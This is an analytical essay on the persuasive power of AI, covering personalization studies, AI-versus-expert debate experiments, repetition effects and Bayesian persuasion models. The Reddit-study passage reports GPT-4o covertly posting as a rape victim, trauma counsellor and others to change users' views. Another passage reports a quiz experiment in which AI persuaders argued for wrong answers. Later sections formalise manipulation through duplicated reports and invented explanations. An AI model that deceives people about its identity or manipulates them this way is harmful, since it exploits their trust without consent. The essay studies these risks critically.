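Six facts are very little to know about a person, but by late 2025 few studies of AI persuasion had used even that many. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalized the AI's messages. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models much more, including the listener's initial opinion and written reasons for it, but measured a gain of only 0.4 points.

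This small gain is less surprising given that even the AI without personal data could read what the listener wrote and answer her objections. If the shopkeeper types that she is worried about deliveries, any competent persuader will talk about deliveries, whether or not it knows her age. Such experiments measure how much advance knowledge adds to what the listener reveals in conversation. The total value of fitting a message to one person could be larger.

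To test memory, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss personal relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had summaries of earlier conversations. Another had a description of the participant, based on a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes and covered personality, life events and hobbies. A third had no information from outside the current conversation.

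People came to see the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them differently over the five days, but mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalization had some effect on how they sought advice and shared information. The AI was giving advice and wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a position. Akbulut and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 7.5 points, ten times the gain in the worked example.

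An AI that remembers a person may gain influence by becoming something like a friend. In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe, giving a chatbot access to past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, although they did not enjoy talking to it more. If people take a friend's advice more readily, memory could make an AI more persuasive even when it never uses what it remembers to choose an argument. None of these experiments has tested this over months with an AI that is trying to persuade.

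### The Reddit study

Researchers in Zurich tested personalization outside the laboratory, without asking the people involved. They had GPT-4o post through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some of its comments drew on personal details that another model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. The researchers abandoned plans to publish after a public outcry.

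According to Linch, the AI accounts were more successful than 98% of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged written arguments in the style of the forum, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. But the two tests differed in much more than personalization. OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users reported whether someone had changed their minds.

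The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. An invented life story that fits the listener's concerns is a powerful kind of personalization, but most of the humans the AI competed with presumably did not invent one. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have shared painful experiences with the AI without knowing that its stories were invented.

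The evidence is weak for other reasons too. No journal has published the study, and people who post on this forum have invited others to change their minds, which most people with political opinions haven't done. The percentile measures how the AI ranked, not how far it moved anyone, and if most users hardly ever succeed, an account can outrank 98% of them with a modest success rate. Comparing the AI with other users also doesn't show what the personal details added.

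Linch replies that the deception makes the study more realistic, since anyone who uses AI to gain power illegitimately will also lie. This is a fair point about the danger, but part of the AI's success may have come from saying things that an honest persuader would not, and a dishonest human could have said them too.

### Whether closer knowledge would change the picture

Some sceptics doubt that people differ enough to need individual treatment, and suspect that about a hundred types of listener would capture most of the benefit. The formula strengthens this objection because the gain depends on the standard deviation of the differences, not their variance. If a hundred types accounted for half of the variance in τ, knowing everyone's type perfectly would give √0.5, or 71%, of the benefit of knowing every individual perfectly. If they accounted for 80%, it would give 89%.

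No one has counted how many types of people there are, but Tappin and colleagues' result is what one would expect if writing for a few types were enough. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) similarly argues that campaigns can raise support for climate policy with broad appeals, without showing each person a different side of the policy. A well-run human campaign can write for a hundred types. If the objection is right, personalization would help an AI beat a lone canvasser but add little to its lead over a team with data and testing tools.

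A second objection is that individuals are hard to predict even with a lot of data. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about families, collected from a child's birth onwards, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes, such as eviction. Their predictions were hardly more accurate than those of a simple model that used four facts.

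Explaining 20% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and explaining 5% to about 0.22. In the worked example, those correlations would add 1.1 and 0.6 points, so a persuader can benefit from predictions that would be nearly useless for planning someone's life. But researchers can eventually observe whether a family lost its home, whereas a persuader never learns how the same resident would have responded to a different letter. The difference between two letters' effects on one person is therefore harder to learn than a life outcome, although years of chance events affect a reaction to a letter less.

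Spouses often fail to change each other's minds about politics or housework, though they know more about each other than any database contains. These failures are only limited evidence that close knowledge of a person gives little persuasive power. Couples notice the disagreements that remain and forget the hundreds they have settled, and a spouse has few messages to choose from. In the worked example, a wife who could predict her husband's reactions with a correlation of 0.6, and chose the best of ten equally good arguments, would gain only about 0.9 points, too little to notice in a single conversation. The gain could be much larger only if τ were large, and the failures of spouses are some evidence that it isn't, at least for opinions people have held for years.

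Believers in superpersuasion can reply that nobody has yet tested a very detailed model of a person. Years of messages, searches and conversations with a chatbot would reveal far more than a questionnaire. A persuader could also try different approaches on the same person over many months and learn from her reactions more directly than any survey allows. Better data can raise ρ but not τ, which depends on how much people actually differ. With 100 equally good letters and a ρ of 0.3, adding 10 points would require a τ of about 13 points. Even with perfect prediction, it would require a τ of 4 points, four times the spread in the example.

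Inconsistent preferences might make that spread larger than ordinary letters suggest. A resident may want both a quiet street for her children and a parking space outside the bakery, without ever having weighed one against the other. A persuader who knows her well will know about both wishes, and she may support or oppose the closure depending on which one the persuader brings up first and in what words. In theory, a person who prefers a car-free street to free parking, free parking to lower taxes, and lower taxes to a car-free street would accept a series of swaps that left her where she began, and might pay a little for each.

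Real people tend to notice when their choices lead them back to where they started. Opponents can also exploit the same inconsistency, so a canvasser who opposes the closure can mention the bakery the next day. Once the resident has had to choose between the two wishes, she may make a lasting choice, perhaps against the persuader. Inconsistencies are therefore most useful to a persuader for immediate decisions, such as signing a petition on the doorstep, and less useful for an opinion that has to survive a conversation with her neighbours.

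## Volume, speed and repetition

An AI might persuade a resident by telling her more, or by telling her the same thing more often, even if its letter is no better. A canvasser types slowly, has other houses to visit and can't come back every week, while a language model writes several hundred words in seconds and a second conversation costs almost nothing. Throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers per unit of time, is the best-supported explanation of why AI persuaded people better than expert humans did in 2026.

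### AI against the experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments with expert persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. In total, 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a human.

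The researchers gave the humans several advantages. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue best, and every group used their list. The best persuaders won up to £1,000, and debaters earned a further £8.50 or so per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

AI still led random online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, tournament winners by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In two of the experiments, more listeners dropped out of conversations with humans than out of the other conversations, which could have distorted the comparison. But AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made the assumptions about dropouts that were least favourable to it.

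The lead held for all ten policies and ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among people who initially disagreed, at 8.7 points for a listener at the 25th percentile of initial agreement compared with 3.7 at the 75th. The upper limit of the 100-point scale probably explains part of this difference.

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average. These estimates came from 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before coaching and one from after. Within each group, the persuaders' true effects seemed to differ very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If those effects followed a bell curve, a one-in-8-billion debater would be about 4.5 points better than the average debater, and only just level with the AI. A few hundred persuaders are too few to show whether the curve keeps that shape at such extremes, but nothing in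 these data suggests that there are exceptionally persuasive outliers.

### The donation experiment

For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The median conversation lasted ten minutes, and listeners could then give away part of their £1 bonus.

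In the June 2026 version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The current version revises these figures, putting the canvassers' increase at 6.6 pence, but the AI's increase is still more than twice as large. Listeners also rated the AI higher on seven things that may encourage giving, such as helping them plan how to act, although its instructions covered only one of them.

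This is the best evidence that AI's lead extends beyond opinions, but it doesn't show what caused the lead, because no group of listeners talked to a slowed-down AI. The volume of information may matter less for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Telling the AI to focus on information about the issue produced relatively larger effects on opinions, but not on behaviour.

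### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and as slowly as a debater.

The delay was easy to impose, since software could hold each reply back for about 92 seconds, with some random variation. Length was harder, because some models regularly wrote more than their instructions allowed and others less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day. Write E for the debaters' average length, M for the model's average so far, and p for the share of conversations already completed. Then:

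new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

If debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. If the model meets that target, its final average will be 51.

The estimated difference in effect between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points and the slowed version by 4.2. Because software assigned the listeners at random, the restrictions must have caused the drop in the AI's effect, unless it arose by chance.

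Listeners' ratings suggest that the slowed AI mainly lacked strong arguments and new information. Ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and listeners found the slowed AI more human. However, the researchers restricted length and speed together, so part of the loss may have come from boredom during a minute and a half of silence, regardless of what the next message contained.

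### Counting the claims

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the AI packs more information into a conversation. They used software to pick out every verifiable factual claim and check it against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12.

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI models, the groups with more claims tended to show larger persuasive effects. In the June version, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

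The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This makes sense if listeners seldom notice which claims are false. Suppose two models each make 30 claims about car-free streets, and the first gets 27 right while the second gets 18 right. A resident who can't tell which claims are false during a 14-minute chat will respond to all 30 in both cases, so a count of accurate claims would wrongly predict that the first model persuades her more. This doesn't mean that lying helps, and the levers study found that it didn't.

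A correlation across 13 groups is weak evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. Models that make many claims may also choose better examples or answer objections more directly. With so few groups, one or two can strongly affect the fitted line. Averages also hide the variation between conversations, so the 89% figure doesn't mean that the number of claims would predict how much any one person's view will change. Within a single conversation, persuasion could even lead to more claims, because a listener who finds the case convincing may keep talking and hear more of it.

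One comparison fits the explanation badly. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies roughly 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters made up for having fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by sensing which point mattered to the listener, or many of the AI's extra claims did little to persuade.

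Other experiments also suggest that the number of claims or words isn't enough to explain persuasion. The most persuasive conversations in the levers study had an effect of 15.9 points with 22.1 claims each, according to The Decoder, although the issues and models were different. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz, and both sides could earn money. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question and succeeded 60% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 70 words and succeeded 68% of the time. DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words, over three times as many as the humans, but its overall lead over them could have been chance. The evidence that word count explained Claude's lead was inconclusive. Extreme words such as "completely" and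 "totally" were more clearly associated with success.

There is better evidence that facts of some kind matter. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots in election experiments were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. But this doesn't show that 37 facts persuade more than 12. Researchers could test the effect of the number by instructing one model to write replies of a fixed length and randomly assigning it to make 5, 15 or 40 claims in the same conversation.

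### Which ceiling the AI broke

When held to the same length and speed, the AI was only about as persuasive as the best humans tested. Nobody had searched through a million scripts to find its arguments, and nothing suggests that a human couldn't have thought of them. The AI used ordinary facts, but more of them than the debaters did. Its 4-point lead over the coached debaters is real, but it is poor evidence that there are strange, powerful messages no human could devise.

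Much of the humans' disadvantage came from having to type. A debater who needs 95 seconds for 54 words produces about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at about 150. The software also slowed them down. To keep out AI-generated text, it blocked copying and pasting, and it didn't let persuaders type while the listener was writing. The researchers acknowledge that people who can paste in prepared answers might do better. Campaign staff could write two hundred good paragraphs about the high street in advance and send the right one within seconds. They might match the AI's throughput, but no experiment has compared the two.

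But the tie also understates the AI in some ways. The coached debaters had prepared and practised for many hours, while the AI had only a set of instructions. The researchers imposed short replies on models that usually write long ones, and a model trained to be brief might waste fewer words. The confidence interval is also consistent with a difference of more than a point and a half in either direction. An AI that is as persuasive per word as a world-class debater, and is available to everyone at any hour, would matter a great deal even if a debater could have said everything it said.

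### How much more a listener can take in

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* infers from these results that AI will probably become even more persuasive, because it won through knowledge and speed and both are still improving. The argument is weak on speed, because the AI already replied in under a second and the listener now sets the pace.

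Adults typically read about 240 words a minute. An AI that writes 294 words per reply delivers about 1,760 words over the median of six turns, which take over seven minutes to read. The conversation lasted about 14 minutes, and the reader also had to type replies. Even if she had spent all that time reading, she could have finished at most about 3,400 words, roughly twice what the AI wrote.

The AI could also fit more claims into each sentence. Its normal replies contained about one checkable claim per 48 words, while the slowed version averaged about one per 26. At that density, 3,400 words would hold about 130 claims, three and a half times as many as the AI made.

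The coaching experiment gives two rough estimates of what those claims would be worth. The unrestricted AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters and had an effect 4.1 points larger, which is about 1.4 points per doubling. It made about three times as many as its slowed version and had an effect 4.2 points larger, or 2.6 points per doubling. If the number of claims caused all of the difference, and the pattern continued:

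gain = (1.4 to 2.6) × log₂(130 / 37) ≈ 2.5 to 4.7 points

The AI's effect in that experiment was about 14 points, so a chat containing as many claims as the resident had time to read might reach 16 to 19. To reach 30 points, even at the higher rate, the AI would need about 2,800 claims, which would take five hours to read without a break. These figures are probably too generous to the AI, since nobody absorbs 130 facts about a high street in a quarter of an hour, and a resident who is only reading can't raise the objection that matters to her.

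Comparing conversations with single messages provides a check on this estimate. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than one 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A text that takes less than a minute to read thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The conversation also let the AI respond to what participants said, so volume alone may account for only part of the difference. Earlier experiments by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message, which also suggests that volume adds relatively little.

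More hours would help only if people were willing to spend them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in conversation without paying them. An AI that talks to a million residents for a minute each produces a million minutes of conversation, but each resident receives only one.

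### The same claim again

A persuader can use volume to repeat a claim as well as to make more claims. People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Most experiments on the effect repeated each statement only a few times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Ratings of truth kept rising, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The biggest single increase came from the second exposure. On an exactly logarithmic curve:

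rating after n exposures = rating after one + c × ln n

Here c sets the size of the effect. The second exposure adds c × 0.69, and all 26 repeats together add c × 3.30, so the first repeat alone provides about a fifth of the total. To double that total, a persuader would have to show the statement 729 times. A persuader that never tires therefore has only a slight advantage, because a human campaign can easily manage the first few repeats. Trivia is also an easy case, because few people have an opinion about an obscure fact. The shop owner, however, has her own reasons to reject the claim that cars don't bring customers.

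Repeating an advertisement too often can make people like the brand less. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined the results of many experiments and found that attitudes towards a brand improved up to about ten exposures and then declined, while memory of the ad kept improving until at least the eighth. Attitudes improved more when the exposures were spaced out than when they were close together.

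An AI could delay the fatigue by never using the same words twice. It could present one argument about footfall as a story, then a statistic, then a question, and the resident might even mistake the three versions for three arguments. Advertising agencies already vary their ads for this reason, but an AI could do it separately for each person. None of these experiments shows how long variation postpones the decline.

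### Talking to the same AI again

Repeated conversations could make a persuader more effective or less. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI persuaders became less effective within a single session. Each person answered ten questions with the same persuader. People initially followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed the human persuaders, but Claude's success rate fell by about a point with every question. DeepSeek started about 7 points above the humans and lost 0.8 points per question. The humans' success rate did not change.

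The decline was clear only when the AI argued for wrong answers. Participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later followed Claude in 60.5% of cases, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no significant difference for human persuaders. People evidently became warier of an AI they had caught misleading them. An honest persuader might have kept most of its advantage. Participants also answered ten different questions in quick succession, so the experiment did not test repeated attempts to change the same opinion.

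*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a data set that comes closer to the case that matters. In the spring of 2025, Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After each session, they reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion. But the AI was instructed to point out fallacies and stay on topic, not to argue for a position, and there was no control group. The data can therefore show how these self-reports change from week to week, but not whether a fourth conversation moves people further than a third did.

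### Fading and accumulation

Whether repetition adds up also depends on how much of each conversation's effect is left when the next one begins. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vanguard reports that about a third remained in American election experiments. In the follow-up to the expert experiments, five to ten months later, only about 15% of the AI's effect was left (1.9 of 12.9 points). The researchers also gave listeners from the donation experiment another £1 and detected no remaining effect on how much the listeners donated. They had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments.

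Some effects last longer. Sheen (2025) tested conversations with GPT-3.5 about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the changes in opinion remained after a week, but after seven weeks only arguments told as stories still had an effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot nudged people towards more lenient moral judgements and that they had not drifted back after two weeks, though the experiment was small.

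Suppose that a share r of the effect survives until the next conversation. If every conversation added its full 12.9 points, the effect just after each one would build up towards 12.9 / (1 − r). But later conversations should add less, because the AI has already used its best arguments and the people who were easiest to move have already moved. A simple way to represent this is to let L be the largest average shift that any number of conversations could produce, and to let each conversation close the same share f of the remaining distance to it. The first conversation gives f = 12.9 / L. In the long run:

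effect just after a conversation = f × L / (1 − r × (1 − f))

The table uses the measured survival rates of 15% for conversations about twice a year and 40% for monthly ones. If the effect fades steadily during the first month, about 80% of it remains after a week. The values of L are invented.

| Largest possible shift L | Twice a year | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 13.6 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
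| 50 points | 14.5 | 18.3 | 31.7 |
| No limit | 15.2 | 21.5 | 64.5 |

If conversations happen twice a year, nearly all of each one's effect replaces what has faded since the last, whatever the limit. Monthly conversations add a few points more. The effect grows large only if conversations are weekly and the limit is high, and nobody has measured the limit. These figures are for the moment after a conversation, so the average over the month would be lower.

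The model may overstate how quickly the effect fades. If the effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after five months, yet 1.9 points did. Perhaps some listeners change their minds permanently while the rest gradually return to their old views. If each conversation permanently added 1.9 points, ten would add 19. Repetition might also make opinions last longer, as it does with memories. But the residents would hear from the other side in the meantime, and the tenth conversation would probably have a smaller lasting effect than the first.

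Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future work. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations about the same policy, with a control group that talks to an AI just as often about something else. The trial would measure their opinions again six months later. Keeping participants would be difficult. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, only 814 completed all four weekly conversations.

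## What a message can do to a listener who weighs evidence correctly

Nobody has measured the largest shift that any number of conversations could produce in a real person. For an idealised listener, however, economists have worked out the answer. It turns the sceptics' claim that listeners can judge truth into an exact one:

If a listener knows how the persuader chose the evidence, weighs it correctly and has fixed preferences, her average belief afterwards equals her belief beforehand. A persuader can therefore raise her belief from p to t or higher in at most p/t of cases.

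The average runs over everything the evidence might have turned out to show, not over different listeners. A belief here is a probability. The listener's belief before she sees the evidence is her prior, and her belief afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that shops would gain from closing the high street to cars. She then reads a survey of traders that predicts a gain. If such surveys predict a gain 80% of the time when shops would gain and 40% of the time when they wouldn't, her odds should double to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

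### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks how far a persuader can move a listener who weighs evidence correctly and knows that he wants to manipulate her. In its main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order.

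| Investigation | Guilty convicted, of 30 | Innocent convicted, of 70 | Total convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. When the judge sees incriminating evidence, she knows that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. When the evidence clears a defendant, she is certain that he is innocent. Giving up those 40 cases makes the prosecutor's evidence strong enough in the other 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare him to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, and so becomes more credible to the rest.

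The judge knows all this and still convicts 60 of the 100 defendants. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

No design can do better. If the judge could expect the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Her average posterior must therefore equal her prior, p. If she reaches the threshold t in a share q of cases, her average belief is at least q × t, even if she ends up at zero in all the others. So:

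q × t ≤ p, which gives q ≤ p/t (and never more than 1)

With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the maximum chance of persuading the listener is 60%. With a prior of 1% and the same threshold, it is 2%, or 1.1% if the listener wants to be 90% sure. The persuader's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, so a superintelligent prosecutor facing this judge would also get at most 60 convictions in 100 cases.

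Intelligence can still help a persuader get close to the maximum. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior. He knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, which is compatible with any prior from 20% to 70%. If he cautiously designs his investigation for a prior of 20%, it will incriminate a quarter of the innocent. If the true prior is 30%, he then gets 47.5 convictions per hundred defendants instead of the maximum of 60. A persuader who knew the judge better could gain the other 12.5, but no more. Finding persuasive messages also takes computation, which *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats as a key part of the effort persuasion takes. An AI could have a large advantage in computation without raising the maximum.

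The bound doesn't prevent anyone from persuading people of surprising truths. If the claim is true, good evidence can take a listener from 1% to 99%, and she is right to move. For false claims, the same reasoning gives:

share of false claims she accepts ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − t) / t)

At a prior of 1% and a threshold of 50%, this is about 1%. But the guarantee depends on how accurate her prior is. If residents give a 1% chance to a kind of claim that is true half the time, an honest AI with good evidence could convince them in half of all cases.

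### What the bound assumes

The result depends on three main assumptions:

1. The listener knows how the persuader selected the evidence.
2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. Her preferences stay the same, and the persuader cannot pay or threaten her.

The assumption that the persuader can commit himself to an investigation is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers have to register a trial before it starts if they want a major journal to consider it. The assumption is also generous to the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he would gain no more, and perhaps less, if he could send whatever messages he liked to a listener who understood his incentives.

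Campaigns, however, seldom disclose how many surveys they looked at. Suppose a campaign commissioned ten independent surveys like the one in the first example and sent the resident one that predicted a gain. Even if the shops were going to lose, the chance that at least one of the ten would predict a gain is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. The survey in her letter is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but she will still double her odds if she thinks it was the only one.

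Imperfect knowledge doesn't always hurt the listener. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who has to learn from a finite sample how far to trust the prosecutor's evidence. She does best with a sample of some finite size, because it leads the prosecutor to provide the most informative evidence.

Mistakes in updating can also help or hurt the persuader. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a large class of such mistakes. Suppose the judge moves only half as far from her prior as she should. To bring her to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that justifies 70%, so he can get at most 30/70, or 43%, of defendants convicted. She is then right in 87% of cases, compared with 70% if she updated correctly. As Bervoets, Faure and Renou note, a listener's errors can lead a persuader to reveal more information. If she instead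 moved one and a half times as far as she should, he could get 69% of defendants convicted.

The third assumption excludes much of what people ordinarily call persuasion. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influence through information. But a letter might make the resident care more about quiet streets without changing her beliefs about trade, and the bound does not limit that effect.

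The listener also needs a prior for every possibility. *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong in which an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most real cases nobody can list the possible states of the world. A resident who has never thought about delivery bikes has no prior about them, so an AI that raises the subject may change her view in a way the model doesn't describe.

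### The same evidence ten times

Correlation neglect is the tendency to treat repeated or overlapping evidence as independent. It violates the second assumption and helps a persuader with unlimited time. Suppose the resident gives a 1% chance to the claim that the closure would double the shops' trade. One survey should double her odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. The campaign then publishes the survey on ten websites, worded differently each time. The nine extra versions add no evidence, since they all report the same traders' answers.

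A resident who takes them for ten separate surveys doubles her odds ten times, which multiplies them by 2^10 = 1,024. Her odds are then 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, worked out what this does to the bound. Take a report that always supports a true claim and supports a false one with probability f. To a listener who ignores the overlap, m copies multiply the odds by (1/f)^m. To bring her to 50%, the persuader therefore only needs f = (p/(1 − p))^(1/m), and then:

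share of cases in which she is persuaded = p + (1 − p) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

| Copies of one report | Prior of 1% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 2 | 11% | 76% |
| 5 | 40% | 89% |
| 10 | 64% | 94% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

If the listener receives only one copy of the report, the earlier bound applies. With ten copies and a prior of 1%, the report can support 63% of false claims and still persuade a listener who treats each copy as independent evidence. A listener who weighed the copies correctly would raise their belief only from 1% to 1.6%.

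Copying one report only pushes beliefs in one direction. With more elaborate arrangements, a persuader who knows the truth could reliably make the listener believe the opposite. Suppose the resident starts at 50% on whether the shops would gain, and receives ten reports that are each right 60% of the time. When the shops would in fact gain, the persuader arranges for four reports to predict a gain and six a loss in two thirds of cases, and for all ten to predict a gain in the rest. Each report is still right 60% of the time (2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 100%), so she is correct about how accurate each one is. But if she thinks the reports are independent, she reads the four-to-six split as evidence of a loss and puts the chance of a gain at only 31%. With one report, the persuader could have misled her that badly in at most about a third of cases.

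Levy and colleagues prove that, whatever the truth is, the persuader can bring such a listener as close as he likes to any belief he chooses, with a probability that approaches one as the number of reports grows. They call this full manipulation.

They also describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the persuader can send as many reports as he wants and control how they are related, while the listener notices no connection between them. A resident who sees the same traders quoted on three websites may well become suspicious. She also usually hears from other persuaders. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, the same economists model rival campaigns that target voters with correlation neglect, and find that the competition increases polarisation among voters at the extremes.

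A human team could also post ten versions, so exceeding the bound this way depends more on the listener's mistake than on superhuman skill.

### Explaining facts the listener already knows

A persuader can also change a listener's beliefs without any new evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021) studies persuaders who offer a new explanation of known facts. The listener adopts the new explanation if it makes those facts more probable than her own explanation does. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly, as if the new explanation were true.

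In their first example, an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. She assumes that all five had the same unknown success rate and that every rate was equally likely to begin with, so she gives the sixth company a 57% chance of success. Someone who wants her to invest now tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Accepting this explanation raises her estimate to 80%. The record has a probability of 8.3% under the new explanation and 1.7% under her own, so she prefers the new one, even though her own is correct.

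This method has a limit too. Write F for the probability that the listener's own explanation gives to the facts. The persuader's explanation has to give them a probability of at least F. At best, it also makes them certain whenever the claim is true. By Bayes' rule:

posterior ≤ prior / F

Suppose an investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good, and that good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad ones in 25%. High returns then have a probability of 35%, and seeing them raises her belief that a fund is good to 43%. She rejects any explanation that makes those returns less likely than she already thought, so even a broker's best possible explanation can raise her belief only to 20/35, or 57%. If she thinks only 10% of funds are good, high returns have a probability of 30%, and the broker can't get her beyond 33%. She would reject a claim that only good funds have high returns, because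 high returns would then have a probability of at most 10%.

Like the prosecutor's bound, this one doesn't depend on how clever the persuader is. But it is loose when the facts are surprising. If the investor's own explanation gave the fund's results a probability of only 7%, the broker could convince her that the fund was certainly good. Long, noisy records are especially useful to him because any particular series of ups and downs was improbable in advance. With ten years of monthly visitor numbers for the high street, a campaigner could find a turning point almost anywhere. In the entrepreneur example, five results are enough to bring the investor's estimate to 99% if she will consider any explanation. Facts that allow only one reading constrain the persuader instead.

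Telling the investor the truth gives her limited protection, because the true explanation often fits the record badly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that an adviser who cares only about her reaching the right estimate should offer a false explanation that leads to that estimate and fits the record better than the true one. Against such an adviser, the persuader could get her to only 76%. If two persuaders want opposite things and she will consider any explanation, they push her back to her prior. Each can answer the other with an explanation in which the facts were bound to happen anyway, so those facts no longer count as evidence. A jury that listened to both sides in this way would reach the same verdict as it would have without the disputed evidence.

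A persuader has more freedom when he can talk to each listener separately. In another example, the broker can persuade both a pessimistic and an optimistic investor by giving each a different explanation, but no single explanation persuades both. An AI that talks to every resident privately would have the same advantage.

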